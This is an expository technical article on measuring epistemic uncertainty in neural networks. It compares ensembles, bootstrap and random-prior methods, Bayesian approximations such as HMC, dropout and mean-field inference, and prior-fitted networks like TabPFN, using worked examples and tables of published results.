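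In tests with 100,000 simulated searches, the evidential model predicted new clicks better than an ordinary model that outputs single probabilities. It needed about 100 passes through the data, whereas the ordinary model had not settled after 1,200. The suggested reason is that the evidential model starts from nearly flat distributions, while the ordinary one must start from a specific and probably wrong guess. This benefit doesn't require the final spread of its distributions to be right.

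Besides seeking a better starting point, the paper treats the spread of its distributions as a rough indication of error. The clicks were simulated, so the true probabilities were known, and the best version of the model placed its distributions around the true values for page position. The paper assesses their widths only by eye, noting that they resembled the variation among ordinary models across 15 runs. Adding a mild reward for entropy made the model less confident about the items but hardly changed how well it predicted clicks, so the clicks alone did not determine how confident the model should be.

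The model also estimated how many clicks the results would receive if they were ordered differently, under conditions unlike those that produced the training data. Most of its distributions gave substantial probability to values near the truth, but a few clearly did not.

Many uses need only a ranking, as when a hospital has a doctor review the 5% of scans with the highest uncertainty. The hospital can use its own scans to choose a threshold that flags 5% of them, but the share of unfamiliar scans above that threshold depends on what those scans look like. Even if the method ranks familiar scans well, the hospital can't tell from that ranking how many unfamiliar ones will go unreviewed. Conformal prediction also sets thresholds from held-out data and has the same problem when the source of the inputs changes. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with several scores based on logits,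 including the energy score. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

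## What does disagreement in an ensemble measure?

In an ensemble, several networks each make an ordinary first-order prediction, and the amount by which those predictions differ serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Because the networks are not trained to output this spread, the method avoids the trouble with losses on single labels, but what the spread means depends on why the networks differ.

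### Three ways to make networks differ

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. As *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the method, it has three steps:

1. Give several networks of the same design different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
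3. Run a new input through all of them and average their class probabilities.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried between 5 and 15 networks. Five were already much better than one, and going beyond ten added little.

A bootstrap ensemble also varies the data. In the classic version, each network gets its own training set, made by drawing N times with replacement from the N original examples. In each set, some examples appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.

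*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which Osband co-wrote before the epinet, adds a random prior, a network with fixed random weights, to each trained network in a bootstrap ensemble. Each member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Suppose the measured distance at a training input is 3 metres, and the fixed networks of two members output 0.8 and −0.5. The trained networks learn to output 2.2 and 3.5, so both members predict 3. Far from the data, the fixed networks might output −0.6 and 1.1. The trained networks haven't been trained to cancel that difference, so the members disagree. As with the epinet, the designer chooses the scale of the fixed networks.

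The table shows how each method treats a coin that has landed heads 7 times in 10, assuming every network reaches the lowest possible loss on its own data.

| Ensemble | Starting weights | Data | Fixed random part | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Vary | Same | None | 0 |
| Bootstrap | Vary | Resampled | None | 0.14 |
| Random priors without resampling | Vary | Same | Varies | 0 |
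| Random priors with resampling | Vary | Resampled | Varies | 0.14 |

Every member of the deep ensemble predicts 0.7, because that prediction has the lowest loss whatever the starting weights. The members agree even though another ten tosses could easily have given 0.6 or 0.8. Disagreement measures how sensitive a prediction is to whatever the designer varied, which here was the starting weights.

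When networks are trained on photographs, different starting weights lead to different solutions that fit the training set about equally well, so the members of a deep ensemble disagree about new images. People hope that these solutions differ most where training data are scarce.

### Errors that all the members share

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a point behind a glass door, but all have learned to predict the distance to the glass instead. They predict 2.98, 2.99, 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 metres, but the point is 4 metres away. The variance of their predictions is 0.0002, and the squared error of their average is 1, 5,000 times larger. Five hundred networks trained the same way would have about the same variance and error.

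Jiménez and colleagues use a standard statistical decomposition to separate this shared error, called bias, from variance. They then divide the variance into a part from the random choice of training data and a "procedural" part from randomness in training. In this small example, two networks with different starting weights train on each of two datasets, and the true average distance is 3.5 metres.

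| | First start | Second start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Dataset B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The average squared distance from the truth is 0.21. It has three parts:

- The average of all four predictions is 3.1, which is 0.4 too low, so the squared bias is 0.16.
- The averages for the two datasets, 2.9 and 3.3, have a variance of 0.04. This is the data part.
- Within each dataset, the two predictions have a variance of 0.01. This is the procedural part.

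Someone who has only dataset A and trains a deep ensemble on it gets predictions of 2.8 and 3.0 and reports a variance of 0.01. With a bootstrap, they could also try to recover the 0.04 by resampling A to imitate drawing a new dataset, but neither method can detect the 0.16.

Bias can arise because no setting of the weights can represent the true curve. Jiménez and colleagues think this matters little for large networks, which can represent almost anything, and that bias from limited data and regularisation matters more. Early stopping and penalties on large weights make a network's predictions vary less from one dataset to another, partly by keeping them all away from the truth in the same direction. These methods can therefore reduce disagreement without reducing error.

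Bias also inflates the aleatoric estimate. A network that learns a mean and a variance for each outcome gets the lowest loss when its variance equals the noise variance plus the squared error of its mean. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the mean is off by 0.4, its noise estimate will be 0.20. A user would conclude that more data could not help, even though most of that estimate comes from a correctable error in the mean.

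### Which parts do the methods capture?

To test this, Jiménez and colleagues compared the variance each method estimated with the total variance across networks retrained on fresh data and from fresh starting weights. One test used the simulated curve on which deep evidential regression had done badly, with rapid oscillations at one end and heavy noise at the other.

The other used records of about 1.2 million New York taxi trips from 2016, with the logarithm of trip duration as the outcome. They could not collect new data from that year, so they split the records into 100 separate sets of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each. The methods under test also trained on 1% of the records. The table gives average variances. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are three ways of approximating a Bayesian neural network.

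| Method | Curve, 100 examples | Curve, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |
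| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |

On the curve, the deep ensemble of ten networks gave a variance about a sixth of the true value with 100 examples and less than a third of it with 500. The procedural part of the true variance was larger than the data part at almost every input. When Jiménez and colleagues removed the data part, the remainder was much closer to the ensemble's estimate, as we would expect if a deep ensemble measures only procedural variance.

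With 100 examples, the ensemble's average gap from the true curve was 0.147. The paper compares such gaps directly with the estimated variances, although gaps must be squared to be in the same units. The ensemble still understated its error, because the average squared gap must be at least 0.022, three times its estimated variance. At the end where the curve oscillates, the networks smoothed over it in similar ways, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and the misfit was counted as noise. With more data, the ensemble became more confident there but still overestimated the noise.

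For the taxi trips, the published differences imply that the true variance of 0.0129 consisted of 0.0096 from the training procedure and 0.0033 from the data. The deep ensemble's 0.0083 is close to the procedural part. The bootstrap's 0.0082 is harder to explain. Each of its members had its own resample but was otherwise set up like those of the deep ensemble, so its variance should also have included some of the data part. Jiménez and colleagues point out that a bootstrap can only reuse the examples it has and is approximate in small samples. That might explain why the data part is too small, but not why the total is below the procedural part alone.

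The deep ensemble also understated the variance for most individual taxi trips, about 80% of them according to the paper's text, though a figure caption implies about 70%.

They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This fits the ensembles, but not every method in the table. With 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation produced variance estimates more than 50 times the variance of the retrained networks. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the curve. The Laplace approximation's near-match on the taxi trips is therefore weak evidence that it captured the right parts of the uncertainty.

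### Lack of data, or lack of size?

Several results suggest that disagreement in an ensemble depends heavily on the size of the networks. If disagreement represents a shortage of data, it should depend more on the data than on network size.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. By this measure, the uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction exactly equals its members' average uncertainty plus the variance among their predictions. For example, if the only classes are "cat" and "dog" and two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The variance, summed over both classes, adds 0.02, so the averaged prediction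 has an uncertainty of 0.32.

As earlier work had found, the members disagreed more about images from a different source than about ordinary test images. But this difference almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement was higher on the new images almost entirely because each network was already less sure of them. It therefore provided almost no information for detecting the change of source beyond what the individual networks' confidence already provided.

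These images showed the same classes as the training set, in new photographs or with added blur and fog, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar classes. Evidence on unfamiliar classes is mixed. Aldomà and colleagues found that five networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not systematically disagree more about house numbers, but Shen and Wornell found that a network that imitates an ensemble detected house numbers well.

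Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both also improved on one small network for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. For the Brier score, an ensemble's improvement over its members' average score equals the variance among their predictions, whatever the label. High disagreement about an image is therefore a sign that a larger network would do better on it than a small one. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve predictions.

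Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for random-feature models. Such a model is like a network with one hidden layer, where the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the output weights are trained. It is overparameterised if it has more hidden units than training examples, which lets it fit every example exactly.

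Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many of these models is the same as a single model with infinitely many hidden units. An ensemble's variance is the average squared distance of its members' predictions from their mean, which in this case is the infinitely wide model's prediction. So the variance measures how far a prediction would move if the model became infinitely wide.

This doesn't rule out a connection with missing data. If the random features follow a normal distribution, the variance at an input equals

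Bayesian variance × constant / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of hidden units and N the number of examples. The "Bayesian variance" is that of a matching Gaussian process, and the constant is the same for every input. Disagreement then ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process would. But its size depends on the width. With six examples, going from 200 hidden units to 2,000 cuts the variance to about a tenth, although nobody has collected any more data. When Dern and colleagues used ReLU features, which do not follow a normal distribution, even the pattern across inputs differed substantially from the Gaussian process.

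The theory also implies that disagreement in these ensembles does not reflect noise in the training labels. Suppose someone measures a distance as 3.2 metres with an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Every member fits the measurement exactly, so they all predict 3.2 metres for that input and their disagreement is zero. Training on a repeat measurement instead could have moved all the predictions by 0.2 metres.

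The theorem is exact only for models trained without a penalty on their weights, and neural networks, unlike those models, also train their hidden layers. But in experiments on Californian house prices, ensembles of ordinary networks performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from how averaging reduces variance. If the predictions of individual networks have a variance of 0.02, the averages of groups of four have a variance of 0.005, and the averages of groups of 16 have a variance of 0.00125. Someone who treated each group as one large model would find almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though the training data and the individual networks are unchanged and the networks within each group still disagree.

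Kirsch showed this by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, their mutual information on images of house numbers fell sharply, but their ability to detect those images declined only slowly.

The more speculative proposal is that one wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Consistent with this, Kirsch found that as networks trained on handwritten digits became wider, their accuracy stayed stable but their mutual information fell. They also became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images of clothing. Width therefore lowered the reported uncertainty without harming the ranking of images, so a threshold chosen for small networks would be wrong for large ones. Kirsch accepts that the pattern could have other explanations, but reports recovering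 some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large networks into sub-models that disagree.

Kirsch also cites a theory that infinitely wide networks all train to the same function, whatever their starting weights. That is true if the network's output is zero before training. With ordinary random weights, the initial output is a random function, and training removes the randomness only where labels constrain the function. Some disagreement can therefore remain at any width. Random priors use this by adding a fixed random function whose scale doesn't depend on the width of the trained part.

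### Putting an ensemble into one network

Distilling an ensemble means training a single network to imitate it, so that a user can get the ensemble's spread without running every member. Shen and Wornell tested this with 100 randomly initialized networks, 100 dropout runs of one network, and their own bootstrap, in which each of 100 classifiers trains on a random 80% of the data. For each training image, the single network learns to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the 100 predictions.

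This is difficult if the classifiers are nearly certain, so Shen and Wornell soften the predictions at the start of training. They divide the logits by a "temperature", which starts at 5 and falls to 1 over the first 30 passes for CIFAR-10 and the first 60 for CIFAR-100.

The table gives some of their results, with AUROC multiplied by 100. "Unfamiliar" means using mutual information to detect images from another dataset. "Errors" means using the highest class probability to detect images the network misclassified. Fisher evidential learning is a variant of the classifier by Sensoy and colleagues. Neither it nor belief matching is trained to imitate another model.

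| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar: house numbers | Unfamiliar: Tiny ImageNet | Errors, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Errors, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap distillation | 89.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 85.7 |
| Ensemble distillation | 89.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| Dropout distillation | 89.1 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Belief matching | 88.7 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
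| Fisher evidential learning | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.1 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 86.1 |

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation performs only slightly better than belief matching, which takes far less computation to train. The advantage is clearer on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy is 11 points higher. Ensemble distillation also detected unfamiliar images better there, scoring 78.1 against belief matching's 71.5 on house numbers and 76.6 against 71.4 on Tiny ImageNet. The scores for detecting errors depend only on the average prediction, so they are not evidence about the spread of predictions.

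With bootstrap distillation, unlike the standard evidential losses, stated epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. It should fall, but it could still have been the wrong size throughout. Two subsets that each contain 80% of the same data overlap heavily, so models trained on them differ less than models trained on fresh datasets. For a coin that landed heads 70 times in 100 tosses, the frequencies in random 80% subsets have a standard deviation of 0.023, half the 0.046 expected across fresh sets of 100 tosses. A network that reproduced the spread across subsets exactly would therefore report half the spread it should. Any error that all 100 classifiers share would also remain after the reported uncertainty had fallen to zero.

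Prediction takes a single forward pass, but training takes a lot of computation. Training a hundred classifiers, each on 80% of the data, takes about as much computation as 80 ordinary training runs, and training the final network adds to that. Fewer classifiers would need less computation, but detection improved as Shen and Wornell increased the number from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100.

The final network also learns the classifiers' disagreement from the training images. Most of the classifiers were trained on those same images, so they probably agree more about them than about new ones. In bootstrap distillation, about 20 of the 100 classifiers were not trained on a given training image, whereas in ensemble distillation every classifier was trained on every image. This may be why the bootstrap version detected unfamiliar images slightly better.

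A network trained to imitate an ensemble has no examples of the ensemble's disagreement on inputs unlike the training images. If 100 animal classifiers gave widely different answers for a photograph of a lorry, the network trained to imitate them could still report a narrow distribution without increasing its training loss.

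## Does a Bayesian network give a more faithful report?

The spread of an ensemble's predictions depends on what the designer chooses to vary. In a Bayesian neural network, the designer instead represents uncertainty directly by choosing a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, before training. Each setting of the weights gives a first-order prediction for every input, so the prior also defines a distribution over functions from inputs to predictions. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each setting by the probability that the setting gave to the observed labels, then rescaling the products to total 1.

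Suppose two weight settings are equally likely before the training data are seen, and the training labels have probability 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second. Their posterior probabilities are then 80% and 20%. If the chance that a new photograph shows a cat is 0.9 under the first setting and 0.4 under the second, the second-order prediction Q for that photograph is 0.9 with probability 80% and 0.4 with probability 20%. A real network has infinitely many possible settings, so users approximate Q with a sample from the posterior.

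This report is honest by construction, in the sense that Q is exactly the belief that follows from the prior, the model and the data. If the true function were drawn from the prior, the stated variance would also equal the expected squared error at every input, including inputs far from the data. In practice the true function is not drawn from the prior, so the stated variance is not guaranteed to match the error.

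### A straight line observed at two points

A linear model shows what the guarantee depends on. Suppose an outcome equals a slope times x, plus noise with variance 1, and the prior for the slope is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every observation is at x = 1 or x = −1, so each one adds 1 to the slope's precision (1 divided by its variance). The precision starts at 1, so after ten observations it is 11 and the slope's standard deviation is √(1/11), or about 0.30.

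The predicted mean at x is the slope times x, so its standard deviation is 0.30 at x = 1 and 3.0 at x = 10. After 10,000 observations, the standard deviation at x = 10 falls to 0.1 even though none of the observations were made there, so the earlier value of 3.0 only looked like sensible caution about a distant input.

That confidence is right if the true function is linear. With a true slope of 2, the learner reports about 20 ± 0.1 at x = 10, where the true value is 20. But the curve 2x³ equals 2x at both 1 and −1, so it would produce the same data. The learner would then still report about 20 ± 0.1 at x = 10, where the true value would be 2,000.

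A second learner allows for a bend by adding a cubic term, whose coefficient also has the prior N(0, 1).

| Model | Observations | Standard deviation at x = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Line | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Line plus cubic | 10 | 0.31 | 717 |
| Line plus cubic | 10,000 | 0.01 | 700 |

Observations at 1 and −1 determine only the sum of the two coefficients, so their difference keeps its prior uncertainty however many observations arrive. The second learner predicts about 1,010 at x = 10, with a standard deviation of 700, so 20 and 2,000 are both within one and a half standard deviations. Both learners apply Bayes' rule exactly to the same data, but the second learner's standard deviation is 7,000 times the first's.

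A model that cannot represent the true curve can also be confidently wrong where data are plentiful. If the true curve is 2|x|, the outcomes average 2 at both points, and the best line through the origin is flat. After 10,000 observations the first learner predicts 0 ± 0.01 at x = 1. If it also estimated the noise variance, it would get 5 instead of 1 because it would count bias as noise, an error that Jiménez and colleagues describe. Held-out data at x = 1 would reveal the wrong prediction there, but not the one at x = 10.

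A poor prior matters less as observations accumulate, provided the data bear on it. If the true slope is 5, the estimate after ten observations is about 4.5 on average, so the prediction at x = 10 is 4.5 too low, or one and a half times the stated standard deviation. After 10,000 observations, the prediction is 0.005 too low. In the model with a cubic term, by contrast, more data never reduce the influence of the prior on the difference between the coefficients.

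A Bayesian report is therefore a reliable guide to error only if the prior gives reasonable weight to the functions that might be true, the model contains the truth or something close to it, and the computed posterior is accurate. A short formula gives the exact posterior for a line, but according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the posterior is intractable for all but the simplest networks.

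### How close do the approximations come?

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates a network's posterior more accurately than methods that need less computation, but it needs too much for most practical uses. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior and records the particle's position at intervals. Each position is one setting of the weights. If HMC runs for long enough, it samples from the true posterior. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that nobody can be sure how long is enough.

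In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier using 512 specialised processors. On CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data and produced 720 settings of the weights. Separate runs gave similar predictions for most test images, although some weights had clearly not converged.

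The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior by giving every weight an independent normal distribution. "Agreement" is the share of images for which a method and HMC pick the same most probable class. HMC's own agreement figure compares one run with the other two.

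| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

On ordinary images, the most faithful posterior gave the best predictions. The ensemble's predictions agreed with HMC's more often than those of the explicitly Bayesian approximation did, although many people regard ensembles as non-Bayesian. But this comparison uses only average predictions, so we can't tell from it whether the ensemble's spread matches the posterior's.

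Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They proved that two popular approximations often can't produce a narrow spread of predictions at two separate clusters of data and a wide spread in the gap between them.

With dropout applied after the first layer, the output variance is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two points it can never exceed the larger of the variances at the ends. It is convex because each hidden unit contributes its squared activation, which is convex, times the variance of its output weight, and the weights are independent, so there are no negative terms that could make the total non-convex. For mean-field distributions, the variance at certain points between the clusters cannot exceed the sum of the variances at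 the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.1 between them with dropout and 0.14 at those points with mean-field, however far apart the clusters are.

These limits come from the approximations, not from Bayesian inference itself. On two clusters of artificial data, HMC gave much wider predictions in the gap between the clusters than at the data. Its predictions in the gap were almost identical to those of a matching Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible. Dropout and mean-field inference were as confident in the gap as at the data.

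Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers both approximations can represent almost any pattern of variance. In practice, training didn't find the right pattern. Even when they started the network from a solution with a wide spread in the gap, further training removed that spread.

They then let each method choose its own training examples from a dataset about ships' propulsion systems. Each method started with five random examples, then 50 times requested the label of the input with the highest variance. The table gives the resulting test errors. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

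| Method | One hidden layer, chosen | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, chosen | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by the uncertainty from exact inference cut the error to about a third of what random choice achieved. With one hidden layer, following the approximate uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random, because mean-field inference never selected examples from some clusters that lay between others. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that an older method, the linearised Laplace approximation, gave much better uncertainty estimates in the gaps. It fits one normal distribution with correlated weights around the trained network, but scales less well to large networks.

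### Uncertainty that moves the wrong way

With exact Bayesian inference, epistemic uncertainty falls on average as data accumulate, as it should. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves this for mutual information. The expected drop equals the information that the new label gives about the label being predicted, which can't be negative. For Ben, who has never seen his coin tossed, mutual information is 0.28 bits before the first toss and 0.20 after it. The difference of 0.08 bits is the information that the first toss gives him about the second.

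Approximate methods don't always behave this way. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that below about 1,000 images, mutual information rose as they added data. Among smaller, fully connected networks, it was lowest in the larger ones trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. Those networks were sometimes worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

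In their later paper, Fellaji and colleagues counted how often mutual information fell when they enlarged the training set. On handwritten digits it fell at every step, for both dropout and ensembles. On CIFAR-10 it fell at 77% of steps for dropout and 42% for ensembles. They also expected larger networks to be more uncertain, since more functions fit the same data. In a linear model with k uncorrelated terms, N observations, and the prior and noise used above, the average variance is k/(1 + N), which grows with k. But in their tests larger networks were nearly always less uncertain, as Kirsch also found for wide networks.

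Both papers describe these methods as Bayesian, but neither tested an accurate posterior. A bad prior can cause the same violations as a bad approximation, so Fellaji and colleagues go too far in concluding that poor approximation is the only possible cause. They reason that exact inference satisfies the first demand, but their theorem averages over the labels that the learner expects. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that a coin is fair and gives a 1% chance to its having two heads. Her mutual information is 0.01 bits. If the coin does have two heads, five tosses raise it to 0.20 bits, even though she updates perfectly.

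They do blame the prior, or the penalty that acts as one, for the low uncertainty with little data. Their remedy is an ensemble in which each network is slightly biased towards a different class, as if every 20 real examples came with one invented example of that class. This restored the expected trends in at least 96% of steps. But the number of invented examples grows with the number of real ones, so the networks would never stop disagreeing. With unlimited tosses of a fair coin, a network biased towards heads would settle on a 52.4% probability of heads, and one biased towards tails would settle on 47.6%.

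### Accurate posteriors on corrupted images

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones it was less accurate than the ensemble and even than mean-field inference. The gap was much larger on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where the HMC network classified 44% correctly and a single ordinary network 69%. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data never affect.

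Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black (zero) in every training example, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the network's output during training. The labels therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up those pixels in a test image, the Bayesian network multiplies them by random draws from the prior and passes the results on to later layers. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so the trained network ignores those pixels, as does each member of an ensemble.

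The same argument applies to any linear combination of pixels that is constant across the training images. The model with a cubic term has the same structure, because the difference between its coefficients does not affect its predictions at 1 or −1.

A network can lose accuracy and still report its uncertainty faithfully. If its prior makes it likely that edge pixels matter greatly, its predictions should be uncertain when those pixels light up for the first time. The fault is in the prior, since people know that specks at the edge don't change a digit.

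Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues built some of this knowledge into a new prior, which gives first-layer weights very little variance in directions where the training images barely vary. The prior made HMC networks competitive with ensembles on many but not all corruptions. It also assumes that anything that never varied in training is irrelevant. If a scanner marked faulty images with a bright corner, and no faulty image appeared in training, the mark would tend to have little effect on the predictions of a network with this prior.

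### From weights to functions

Few people have an opinion about the weights of a network, so designers usually give them all independent normal priors, which can imply strange functions. Foong and colleagues note that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, the common choice of N(0, 1) for every weight gives the output a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, when the outcomes have been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They instead divide each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the output at a moderate scale.

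With suitable scaling, the prior of an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, a result that *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) traces to work in the 1990s. A designer can also start with a Gaussian process and choose its kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. This lets the designer state assumptions about smoothness directly instead of through the weights.

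The choice of prior can have little effect on a Bayesian network's accuracy and still strongly affect how much of its uncertainty is epistemic. Accuracy on familiar inputs depends mostly on what the data determine, while epistemic uncertainty concerns what the data leave open. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on the scale or shape of the weight prior. In classifying film reviews, priors of three different shapes gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that the network's architecture influences the prior over functions more than the weight prior does. *CLEAR* (2025), a method for calibrating both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, is motivated partly by the observation that the ratio of the two in Bayesian networks is highly sensitive to the prior.

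*CLEAR* also cites studies in which approximations gave better uncertainty estimates than exact inference would have, because the prior was poor. When an approximation does better for this reason, its estimates are not the ones that follow from the stated prior.

### Networks trained to imitate Bayesian inference

A recent approach avoids computing a posterior over weights for each new dataset. A prior-data fitted network learns to make Bayesian predictions from examples of the task:

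1. Draw a random process from a prior over ways of generating data.
2. Use it to generate a synthetic dataset, and hide some of the labels.
3. Train the network to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset, using log loss.
4. Repeat with a very large number of synthetic datasets.

Once the network is trained, the user gives it a whole real dataset and a new input, and gets a prediction in one forward pass. To imitate Ben, a designer would draw each synthetic coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, toss the coin ten times, and train the network to predict the tenth toss from the first nine. Among coins with seven heads in the first nine tosses, the tenth lands heads 73% of the time. Log loss is strictly proper for first-order predictions, so the network minimizes its expected loss by predicting 73% for these coins, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

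The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) argues that such networks will dominate Bayesian prediction. It reports that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in five seconds than any competing method after four hours of tuning.

However, these networks output only the average of Q. They would give 50% for both Ben and Anna, who has tossed her coin 10,000 times. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) stress that this output alone is not enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

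A technique called the martingale posterior can recover the spread from further predictions. It draws an imaginary toss from Ben's 50% forecast and adds the result to his data. If the toss lands heads, his next forecast rises to 67%, and the technique draws the next toss from that. After thousands of imaginary tosses, the share of heads settles, perhaps at 0.2 in one run and 0.9 in another. Over many runs, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is Ben's flat Beta(1, 1). Anna's forecasts hardly move, so 95% of her runs settle between 0.49 and 0.51.

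This works only if the forecasts are coherent, meaning that the average of the possible next forecasts equals the current one. Ben's forecasts are coherent because 67% and 33% average to 50%. Nagler and Rügamer cite evidence that modern transformers, the type of network used here, depart substantially from this property. Calling the network thousands of times would also be slow. They therefore use the network only for the first prediction and make all later updates with a fixed formula.

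Their simulations gave well-calibrated intervals within seconds, but the formula doesn't account for how many training examples lie near the input. It uses only the first prediction, the size of the dataset and the number of input features, so two inputs with the same first prediction get the same epistemic spread, even if one is surrounded by examples and the other has none nearby. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, instead call TabPFN repeatedly and obtain sets that contain the true value about as often as they should, but their method estimates summaries of a whole population, not the prediction at one input.

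### Which prior fits the problem?

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of a stated prior with a learned one. It tests TabPFN v2.5 against Gaussian processes with default settings, mostly on mathematical functions from engineering. Each method gave 95% intervals, and the score for an interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. The table gives errors and scores relative to the standard deviation of the outcomes, and lower is better.

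| Function | Inputs | Examples | Error, Gaussian process | Error, TabPFN | Width + penalty, Gaussian process | Width + penalty, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.111 + 0.000 | 2.270 + 0.190 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 0.467 + 0.033 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 0.655 + 0.001 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.016 | 0.097 | 0.025 + 0.031 | 0.153 + 0.002 |

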